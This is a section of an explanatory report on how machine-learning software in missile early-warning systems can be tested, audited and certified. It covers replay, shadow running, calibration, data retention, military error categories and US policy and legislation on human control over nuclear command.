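The cheapest test is replay. Engineers feed recorded sensor data to the software in its original order and compare the output with what they now know happened. They can repeat the test exactly and compare two programs on the same launches. Northrop Grumman's study of more than 100,000 real and false tracks appears to have used replay. If 50 of those tracks were real and the software kept them all, the result would support a miss rate below about 6%, while the same result with 5,000 real tracks would support a rate below about 0.06%.

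A replay can overstate how well the software performs if engineers include data that would not yet have been available. For instance, a filter that must decide after 40 seconds should not receive measurements from the whole three-minute burn.

Replay is also limited to what the archive contains. If the older software saved only the tracks it formed, engineers cannot find out whether a new detector would have caught launches that the old one missed.

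### Leaving out whole groups

Engineers should test a model on launches they did not use to train it, but choosing those launches at random makes the test too easy. Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles in one night in April 2024. If engineers set aside a random tenth of their archive for testing, about 12 of those missiles would be in the test and about 108 very similar ones would be in the training data.

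Testers can make the test harder by leaving an entire missile type, region or season out of the training data and then testing the model on it. This shows how well the model performs on unfamiliar data. Seasons matter because the angle of sunlight changes through the year. The Soviet satellites gave their false alarm a few days after the autumn equinox, and a filter trained without any September recordings might have had no examples of sunlight at that angle.

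The groups are often small, so the bounds are wide. The test also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because each time engineers adjust the model after seeing the result, they fit it a little more closely to the launches they set aside. They will usually train the final model on the whole archive, so the version they field differs slightly from any they tested.

### Real launches and simulated ones

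Launches that happen after engineers freeze the software give a fairer test, because nobody could have tuned the software to them. A country's own missile tests are the easiest to score, since the launch crew knows the time, place and path. Testers can check the detections against the launch schedule to find misses.

Such tests are too rare to give a tight bound, though. At four intercontinental launches a year, 3,000 trials would take 750 years. Space launches are more common, with 190 in the Missile Warning Center's two-year count, but a rocket going to orbit follows a different path from a missile. Wartime fire is the most realistic test but the hardest to score, because testers may have to work out from radar, wreckage and intelligence reports how many missiles flew, and may never learn about one that every sensor missed.

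Engineers can test warning software against a large nuclear attack only in simulation. They can add a computed missile plume to real frames, which keeps the real clouds and sensor noise, or they can simulate the whole scene. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) accepts that live tests cannot cover every kind of combat, and calls for rigorous comparison of simulated predictions with physical results. For a warning satellite, modellers could predict what the sensor should record from a planned launch, seal the prediction, and compare it with the real frames afterwards. They could also train a second classifier to tell simulated frames from real ones. If the classifier could do this easily, the simulated frames would differ from real ones in some way that the warning software might also learn.

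Both checks work for single launches, but there is no real mass attack to compare with a simulated one. If software caught all of a million simulated launches, the 3/*n* rule would give an upper bound of three in a million on its miss rate, but only for launches in the simulator.

### Shadow running and the FORGE trials

In shadow running, engineers connect new software to live data alongside the old system, and nobody acts on the new software's output. They then examine the cases where the two systems disagree. Shadow running also tests the data links and timing, which a replay of recorded data may leave out.

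When new software runs in shadow alongside the existing system, a launch that both miss produces no disagreement to examine. When only the new software reports a faint plume, someone needs the sensor frames to tell whether it detected a missile or made a mistake. Shadow runs are also too short to give a good estimate of the most important risk, a false attack warning. After a year without one, testers could conclude only that the rate was probably below three a year.

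FORGE, the Space Force's new ground system, is the main public example. *Space Systems Command Completes Key Software Upgrade for OPIR Monitoring at FORGE* (Oxford, 2024) reports that the framework was trialled operationally on real-world events, alongside the older systems, before its delivery in April 2024. The trial showed that the framework could host processing applications and support the centre at Buckley. It provides little evidence about the new processing software, which the 11th Space Warning Squadron accepted only on 23 September 2025.

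Officials said that software was more accurate, but neither Space Operations Command nor Space Systems Command published how many launches the trials included, how long they lasted, or how many launches and false tracks the software misclassified. The commands also did not disclose whether anyone had tested the trained components separately, or on missile types missing from the training data.

Some of this secrecy is justified, because an adversary could use a table of miss rates by missile type to choose its weapons. But without any figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a trial covered 30 launches or 3,000. The acceptance is reasonable evidence that the squadron found the software fit for theatre warning and intelligence work, but the crew responsible for strategic warning has not yet accepted it.

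### Faults and deliberate attacks

Breakdowns are rare in ordinary recordings, so engineers have to create them. They can drop frames, freeze pixels, shift a clock or disconnect a satellite on a test copy, and see whether the software reports a problem or still gives a confident score.

The communications system that Hayes describes is a good case for such a test. It sends messages about an event by a fast path and a slower one built to survive an attack, and a processor deletes the copy that arrives second. Testers could delay or slightly corrupt the second copy and check whether the system counts one missile as two. The test covers only faults that someone has thought of, and probably no one would have thought of the chip fault of June 1980, which turned zeros into twos in outgoing messages.

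In adversarial testing, specialists search for physically possible changes to the input that make the model fail. Engineers can try to repair any weakness the specialists find, but a search that finds none shows only that this team did not succeed with the time and methods it had.

Test data can cause a false alarm, as it did in November 1979. The 2004 directive from USSTRATCOM required units to keep exercise data clearly identified and separate from real data, and to notify the Missile Warning Center 30 minutes and again five minutes before injecting it. But the directive also told units to use operational hardware and software as far as possible, which makes an exercise more realistic but brings the exercise data closer to the live displays.

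### Checking scores and flagging the unfamiliar

To check a classifier's calibration, engineers group past tracks by score and count how many in each group were real missiles. The check is much weaker for extreme scores. If the classifier is well calibrated, engineers should expect one false track among 1,000 that scored 0.999. But if the true rate were three in 1,000, they would still see one or none about a fifth of the time. Because calibration depends on the base rate, engineers have to repeat the check for quiet days and for barrages. They cannot do it at all for a "nuclear attack" score, because the past data contain no nuclear attacks.

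Engineers can also add software that flags inputs unlike the training data. It might measure how far a track lies from the nearest training examples, or compare the outputs of several separately trained models and flag tracks where they disagree. To test the software, engineers leave one missile type out of the training data and count how many missiles of that type the software flags.

A detector that flags unfamiliar events can miss a new missile if the missile looks ordinary in the measurements the software uses. It will also flag some ordinary events. If it flagged 1% of the 6,500 possible missile events that crews follow each month, they would have about 65 extra cases to examine, which seems manageable. The flags help only if a person sees the flagged tracks. A filter that treated "unfamiliar" as "probably false" would hide the missiles that engineers added the detector to catch.

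### After retraining

A retrained model is new software, and the old model's 3,000 successes do not carry over to it. Engineers therefore run a regression test, in which they give both versions the same fixed set of cases. They need to compare the results case by case. If each version misses three of 3,000 launches, the totals match, but the new one may have missed three that the old one detected.

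The fixed test set loses value if engineers keep adjusting the model until it passes. New launches avoid that problem, but they take time to collect. At about 320 missile events a month, if engineers replaced the model every month, each version would face only 320 new cases. Even a perfect score on those would support only the claim that the miss rate is below about 1%. The model would still need updates, however. The 2004 directive already called for quick updates to the missile profiles that crews used, because the threat was constantly changing.

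### What a proof can establish

Formal verification uses mathematical proof instead of testing a sample of inputs. Engineers state a precise property and prove that the software has it for every input in a defined range. They might prove that making a plume brighter, with everything else unchanged, never lowers its score. This would rule out the behaviour of the radio-astronomy detector that missed brighter signals. They might also prove that every track the filter rejects goes into a log, or that the message software never changes a missile count.

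Within its assumptions, a formal proof about software is much stronger than any number of successful tests. But nobody can define "missile" exactly in terms of pixels, so engineers cannot prove that a classifier recognises every missile. They can prove narrower properties that limit the damage when the classifier is wrong. Such a proof also assumes that the hardware works, so it would not have prevented the chip fault of 1980.

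### The data that tests require

Most of these methods depend on raw sensor data that someone has kept.

| Method | What engineers need |
|---|---|
| Replay of a plume detector | Image frames, including those in which the old software found nothing |
| Replay of a track filter | Tracks, plus the frames around them to check the labels |
| Leaving out a type, region or season | The same data, with enough examples in each group |
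| New launches and shadow running | Frames from every disagreement and a sample from quiet periods |
| Simulated scenes | Real frames, as backgrounds and for comparison |
| Injected faults and adversarial testing | Original inputs to alter |
| Calibration | Scores for all tracks, including rejected ones, and a way to check the answers |
| Flagging unfamiliar inputs | The training examples, and the frames behind each warning |
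| Regression tests | A fixed set of inputs in the form the model receives |
| Formal verification | Often none, because the proof concerns the software itself |

Engineers can rerun a track filter using only saved tracks, but they need the sensor frames to find any labels that a crew got wrong.

Data from quiet periods matter because an archive that holds only the moments around each detection cannot reveal a launch that no software detected. The million-pixel sensor in the earlier example, at ten frames a second, would produce about 630 terabytes a year. A random 1% sample would take up about six terabytes and let engineers estimate how often the detector misses something.

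Under Strategic Command's directive in 2004, someone looking for a missile launch or an aircraft accident could request a search of old logs for a given place and 30-minute window. The reply listed the satellites that had detected the event, the highest intensity each had recorded, and whether each had detected motion. This was much less information than a set of image frames would provide, but it could reveal a launch that the crews had never reported.

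### How the military counts errors

The 2011 instruction defines four kinds of reporting error for theatre warning.

| Error | Definition | Errors in the software that it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| False report | A crew releases a report of an event that did not occur or did not meet the release criteria | False tracks that the crew stops |
| Missed event, called "mission failure" | An event meets the criteria but no operator releases it | Launches that nobody ever discovers |
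| Double release | One unit reports a single valid missile under two track numbers | Duplicates that the crew removes before release |
| Mistyping | The final report confuses a theatre missile with an event in the strategic category, or the reverse; other cases are redacted | A wrong type that someone corrects before the final report |

Crews have to cancel a false report with a data message and a conference call. After a double release, they cancel one of the two messages and confirm the valid missile by voice. If a system fault keeps causing errors, the unit can stop sending reports until someone fixes the fault.

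These categories measure the crew and the software together. That is useful for commanders, who care about the final report, but it can hide a deteriorating model. If a classifier began producing twice as many false tracks and the crew caught them all, the number of false reports would not change. If a filter hid a real launch, the launch would count under the instruction as an event that an operator did not release, even though no operator had seen it. To separate the software's performance from the crew's, engineers need a record of the model's output from before the operator's decision.

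Changes in the definition of a false report can also affect the count. In the 2004 directive, a false report was one that did not meet the criteria *and* described an event that did not occur. The 2011 version replaced "and" with "or". A report that described a real event but did not meet the criteria would therefore count as false only under the 2011 version, so a rise in the count could come from the new definition alone.

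The instruction also refers to ten measures of effectiveness that analysts use to evaluate performance after events, but the government redacted the list. Hayes describes the measures as mainly about time, such as how long the system takes to get confirmation from a second kind of sensor, how long a message takes to reach everyone, and how much time is left before impact. Commanders need these figures, but they don't show whether a classifier's output is correct.

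Strategic Command has stricter statistical rules for the weapons themselves. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) describes a 2020 instruction that requires the armed services to test enough weapons each year to detect a set loss of reliability at a set level of confidence. They must also keep a database that includes the reasons for failed tests and has enough detail for a reader to reproduce the calculated figures. Weapon testers have the advantage of choosing a random sample of their own missiles to fire, while testers of warning software depend on other countries' launches. Testers of warning software could still keep records that let others recalculate their figures.

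### The Pentagon's independent testers

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to get an independent view of how weapons perform in realistic conditions. The office's authorised civilian positions fell from 126 to 30 after a reorganisation in May 2025, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

GAO found in its June 2026 review, *Weapon Systems Testing*, that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The reorganisation also created an area for space and strategic warfare, which could help with missile warning if the office can find the specialists it needs.

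GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee classified programmes, and whether the office needs more secure workspace for that. It also questioned the reliance on a repository of test data run by a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses. CBS News reported that the institute had received notice ending all its work for DOT&E. If the Pentagon loses such a repository, later testers may be unable to rerun old cases on new software.

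The office's direction on AI testing is still general. Its annual report, published in March 2026, lists AI among the technologies that need better test facilities. The office promises to overhaul test policy, guidance and manuals, and plans to draw on data from a system's whole life, including the contractor's own tests and early use in the field. This approach suits software that engineers keep retraining, but relying more on a contractor's results increases the office's need for the original data to check them.

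The public can now see less of this work. Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that DOT&E had removed all its public reports from its website by the end of August 2026. Those reports had been one of the few independent sources on SBIRS, including the date when data from its staring sensor finally entered service. FORGE is due to take over strategic warning by early 2027, and outsiders may have to judge it only by its buyers' and suppliers' announcements.

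## Design rules and laws that keep sensor data available

Crews, testers and investigators can check warning software only if the sensor data is stored and they can access it. Engineers can provide both storage and access with fairly ordinary measures. Proposals for such measures seldom include prices, but the hypothetical sensor with a million two-byte pixels and ten frames a second gives a rough idea of the cost.

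| Measure | What it makes possible | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A short clip of frames with each alert | Looking at the scene around a detection | Bandwidth: about 0.8 megabytes per alert |
| Provenance for fused outputs | Tracing a result back to each sensor | Security: it may reveal a secret sensor |
| Labelling tracks instead of deleting them | Seeing what the filter doubts | Time: about seven extra tracks an hour |
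| Audits of rejected tracks | Finding missiles that the filter discarded | Staff: about three analysts |
| A parallel path without machine learning | Comparing two results | Staff to maintain a second program |
| Separate infrared and radar software | Keeping the two kinds of evidence independent | A second development team, and some lost sensitivity |
| Tamper-resistant logs | Proving what the software reported | Security: the log is itself a valuable secret |
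| Practice with unprocessed data | Keeping the skill to read frames | Crew time |

### Sending part of the picture

A satellite with a slow link could crop its frames to a 64-by-64-pixel square around each detection. Ten seconds of that square takes up 0.8 megabytes, compared with 200 megabytes for the full frames, and a one-megabit-per-second link could send it in about seven seconds.

For a barrage of 200 missiles, sending the clips over the same link would take 22 minutes. The satellite could instead send five of the small frames for each missile, spaced two seconds apart, which might be enough to show whether a bright point was climbing. All 200 sets would arrive in about a minute, and operators could then request the full clip for any that looked odd. Neither method would help operators find a plume the software missed, so the satellite would also have to send some randomly chosen frames.

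Clips would probably fit only on the faster of the two message routes that Hayes describes. That route is not built to survive an attack, so crews might lose the clips early in a nuclear war. The track messages would therefore have to be useful on their own.

Provenance takes much less capacity to send. Another 200 bytes could list the sensors, frame times and software version, which would only double the track message in the earlier example. The Defense Innovation Unit already wants provenance in its planned tool. Secrecy is the harder problem, because the list could reveal that an intelligence satellite had contributed. The message could carry a coded reference that only cleared staff can open, but every shift would then need someone with the right clearance.

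Tracks that the filter marks as false but leaves on the screen still take operators' attention. The 6,500 possible missile events a month work out to about nine an hour. If the filter marked 80% of them as false, operators would have about seven labelled tracks an hour to look at. At a minute each, that is manageable on a quiet day. During a barrage, the display could collapse the labelled tracks into a single count that operators could expand.

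### Keeping a second opinion

Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, recommends that warning systems should still work without AI in case it fails or becomes unavailable. Simpler backup software that stays off until then would not expose a confident wrong answer from the AI, because nobody would know the AI had failed. To serve as a check, the backup has to process the same sensor frames all the time and report separately.

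If a tracker running on unfiltered data reported every track it formed, the crew would again see all the false tracks that the filter had removed. Engineers could set the tracker to report only strong signals, or many signals at once. It would then show when the trained model had missed a large attack by bright missiles, but it would be little help if the model had missed a single dim missile.

The American system has had something similar. In 2011, according to Hayes, ground stations in Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Japan could each take data directly from up to three Defense Support Program satellites and process it themselves. Two fixed SBIRS sites could also run at the same time, one as the prime site and the other as backup. Such arrangements protect against equipment failure, but they protect against a classifier's mistakes only if the sites run different software.

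Higgins also suggests using several algorithms trained on different data, so that one bad data set does not affect them all. This should help with wrong labels or sabotage in one archive, but it won't help with a new missile that is missing from every archive. Knight and Leveson also found that even separately written programs can fail together.

Separate software for infrared and radar costs more money and reduces sensitivity. An infrared signal and a radar echo may each be too faint to report alone but convincing together, and only software that processes both would find them. A reasonable compromise is to have each channel reach its own result first, then display the fused result beside the other two.

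### Audits, logs and practice

A random audit of rejected tracks can overlook many missed missiles. Suppose the filter rejects 5,200 tracks a month, which is 80% of the possible events. If an analyst checks 300 of them and finds no missile, the 95% upper bound on the share of real missiles among the rejects is about 1%, so the filter could still be missing up to about 50 missiles a month. Checking all 5,200 at five minutes each would take about 430 hours, or three full-time analysts. That seems a modest amount of work to find the filter's mistakes before engineers train the next version on them. The clips for a month of rejected tracks would fill only about four gigabytes.

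A tamper-resistant log can use hashes. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the number. If each entry in the log includes the hash of the previous entry, an altered entry will no longer match the hash stored in the next one. An insider could hide the change by recomputing all the later hashes, so a second organisation has to hold a copy of the latest hash. This method can reveal later changes to the record, but not whether the record was right to begin with. A complete log of what American satellites had detected and missed would be very useful to an adversary.

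If 100 operators each practiced reading unprocessed frames for an hour a week, the total time would equal about two and a half full-time jobs. They would also need an archive of frames with known answers and training equipment separate from the live displays.

### Would the certification rules catch a retrained model?

The United States already controls changes to its warning system. Under the 2011 instruction that Hayes analyses, a Strategic Command office called J65 certifies SBIRS and Defense Support Program data for both the theatre and the strategic networks. Another office, the Missile Warning Functional Manager's Office, keeps "strict control" of the system's architecture and procedures. It does this partly through Configuration Control Boards, which normally must approve any change to a listed part of a system before anyone makes it.

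These rules could miss a retrained model in two ways. First, certification applies to the sensor data, and a retrained classifier would send messages in the same format, based on the same satellites, so the certificate might stay in force even though the classifier now made different mistakes. Second, the boards would review the new version only if the model's parameters counted as a controlled part of the system, but engineers might treat retraining as a routine data update, like the quick updates to missile profiles that the 2004 directive called for.

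Hayes does not mention any rule on retraining, but newer instructions may include one. A simple rule would be to record the hash of the approved parameter file and treat any file with a different hash as uncertified. The board would also have to examine test results, since it could still approve a bad change.

Such a rule would slow down updates. If engineers retrained a model every month and each review took two months, crews would always be using an outdated version, perhaps one that could not recognise a missile that a newer version could. Theatre crews could receive new versions first, because they already accept more false reports. But they would mostly see regional missiles, so their experience would be limited evidence that the model was ready for strategic warning.

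The system's readiness ratings probably wouldn't show that a model had started to miss one type of missile, either. In 2011, each part of the theatre network took the lowest of the ratings for its sensor, processor and communications, and all three would stay green in this case. Commanders could add a fourth rating for whether crews can reach the raw data and whether the model is working in conditions that engineers have tested.

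### How far the human-control promises reach

The main American commitment is one sentence in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy. In it, the United States promises to keep a person "in the loop" wherever an action is "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" about starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) quote the sentence in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

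On a natural reading, the promise covers at least part of the warning chain, because a missile warning is part of "informing" such a decision. But it does not require the human in the loop to have any particular data, so an operator who sees only a score before releasing a report still counts. Su and colleagues also note that no government has fully explained which actions it considers critical.

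The sentence may have received less thought than its later importance suggests. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that he proposed a statement in mid-2021 and that Defense Department officials found the idea odd. He thinks it got into the review almost because they had "bigger fish to fry". The sentence is policy, not law, so a later administration can replace it. Shanahan reports that General Cotton told senators in March 2025 that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". This is a similar principle, but it doesn't mention informing the President.

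Britain and France joined the United States in a 2022 UN paper that promised human control over the same two kinds of action. The original draft of a 2023 American-led declaration on military AI contained similar wording, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons. According to Su and colleagues, officials from states without nuclear weapons feared that the wording could make a human decision to use them seem legitimate.

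The November 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and the need to consider AI's risks carefully, but it did not cover the information leading up to that decision. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms-control official, told ChinaTalk that he would not call it an agreement, since the two governments had only put the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting. The UN General Assembly has also passed a resolution on AI in nuclear command and control, which includes early warning, but such resolutions do not bind states.

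### What Congress has passed and proposed

Congress has mostly acted through the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets defence policy.

| Provision | Status | Does it cover warning data? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1638, fiscal year 2025 | Law, as a statement of policy | It names early-warning networks as a place where AI could help, but sets no rule for their data |
| AI model assessment framework, fiscal year 2026 | Law | Not specifically; it is a general framework for the department |
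| Senate committee draft, fiscal year 2027 | Proposed in June 2026 | The nuclear ban covers only launch and detonation; other rules on records might apply |

AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an unofficial copy of the text, shows that the first provision demands little. The section states a US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards and gives three examples of them: the working of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out the President's decisions requires positive human action. The last two concern orders sent to the forces, and none of the three concerns a false warning sent to the President. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, says in its *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the section allows AI in early warning while keeping human judgement over the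 use of weapons.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal year 2027 comes closer to protecting data. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would ban AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) also describes it as essentially a ban on using AI to launch nuclear weapons. Like the 2024 statement, the ban would not cover warning software.

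Other parts of the draft would be more useful to a warning crew. It would require systems to give their controllers adequate monitoring data, allow manual control, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. But the framework covers autonomous weapons and military AI involved in the use of force, and a missile-warning classifier does not select targets. A programme office could argue that its warning software is exempt unless Congress or the Pentagon states otherwise. The draft also gives testing duties to DOT&E, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two thirds.

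The draft was still not law on 8 December 2026, the date on the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). One section of that text covers the availability of DOT&E's annual reports, which the office had removed from its website by August, and another covers a repository for tests and evaluations. Both could help outsiders or later testers check a warning system, depending on how much of the material remains secret.

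The U.S. Senate's *SAM AI Bill* (2026), published by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, classes uses relating to nuclear command, control and communications as "high-consequence" applications. These would include an early-warning classifier, even though it does not make launch decisions.

### Is there guidance for AI in nuclear command yet?

The Federation of American Scientists reported after its February 2025 workshop that the United States had no known, agreed guidance for assessing where to use AI in NC3. Participants knew of no metrics for comparing AI with other ways of achieving the same benefit. The workshop was unclassified, so secret guidance may have existed. The certification rules applied to warning data regardless of the software that produced it, but they were not designed to compare a trained filter with alternatives such as hiring more operators.

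LawAI, a legal research institute, lists a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models among the notable provisions of the fiscal year 2026 defence act. The framework gives the department a general process that it lacked in early 2025. But the department could use it to approve a model for its average accuracy without checking whether crews can still reach the frames, and no public metrics specific to NC3 appear to have followed. The Federation's finding is therefore out of date for military AI in general but probably still holds for nuclear warning.

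### How strict should the limits be?

The Federation of American Scientists wants the government to compare AI with simpler technology, reorganisation and changes in doctrine before adopting it. The federation would keep AI out of the most sensitive parts of NC3, such as launch authority, and turn human control into technical requirements and training. Su and colleagues propose stricter standards for higher-risk uses, modelled on the European Union's AI Act, which regulators could apply even to classified systems. They also want nuclear safety reviews to examine how AI models fail, and suggest a shutdown mechanism. Shutting down warning software would be safe only if a path without machine learning was already running, because otherwise the country would have no working warning system.

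Shanahan is more worried about AI outside the formal nuclear system. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He also thinks leaders must know what part AI played in the advice they receive. Tracking the source of information within the warning chain would not be enough to tell them, since an intelligence report written with AI could reach the President by another route.

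McGuire told ChinaTalk that "no AI in NC3" would be "profoundly wrong", because AI will be hugely beneficial to early warning and detection. He would keep AI out of the President's decision to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi adds that faster detection might give a president more time and better information. This is a good objection to a complete ban on machine learning in early warning, since denying a crew better software makes no one safer if the crew then misses a dim missile. But neither the Federation nor Su and colleagues propose one, so the dispute is mostly about which conditions to attach to its use.

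Most of the data-preserving measures would leave the trained model in place, and clips, provenance, audits and logs would barely reduce its performance. Separate infrared and radar software and slow certification could lead to some missed detections, which officials should weigh against the errors these measures prevent. Higgins argues that AI should support decisions without necessarily making them faster, so operators could use the minutes it saves to check the data.

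Hayes wants nuclear states to share their warning procedures with each other, because they have no common vocabulary for discussing false alarms. He calls this a minimum step towards the legal duty to do everything possible to avoid nuclear war. Governments could exchange definitions of a false report, or explain when an operator must look at the sensor data, without revealing what their satellites fail to detect.
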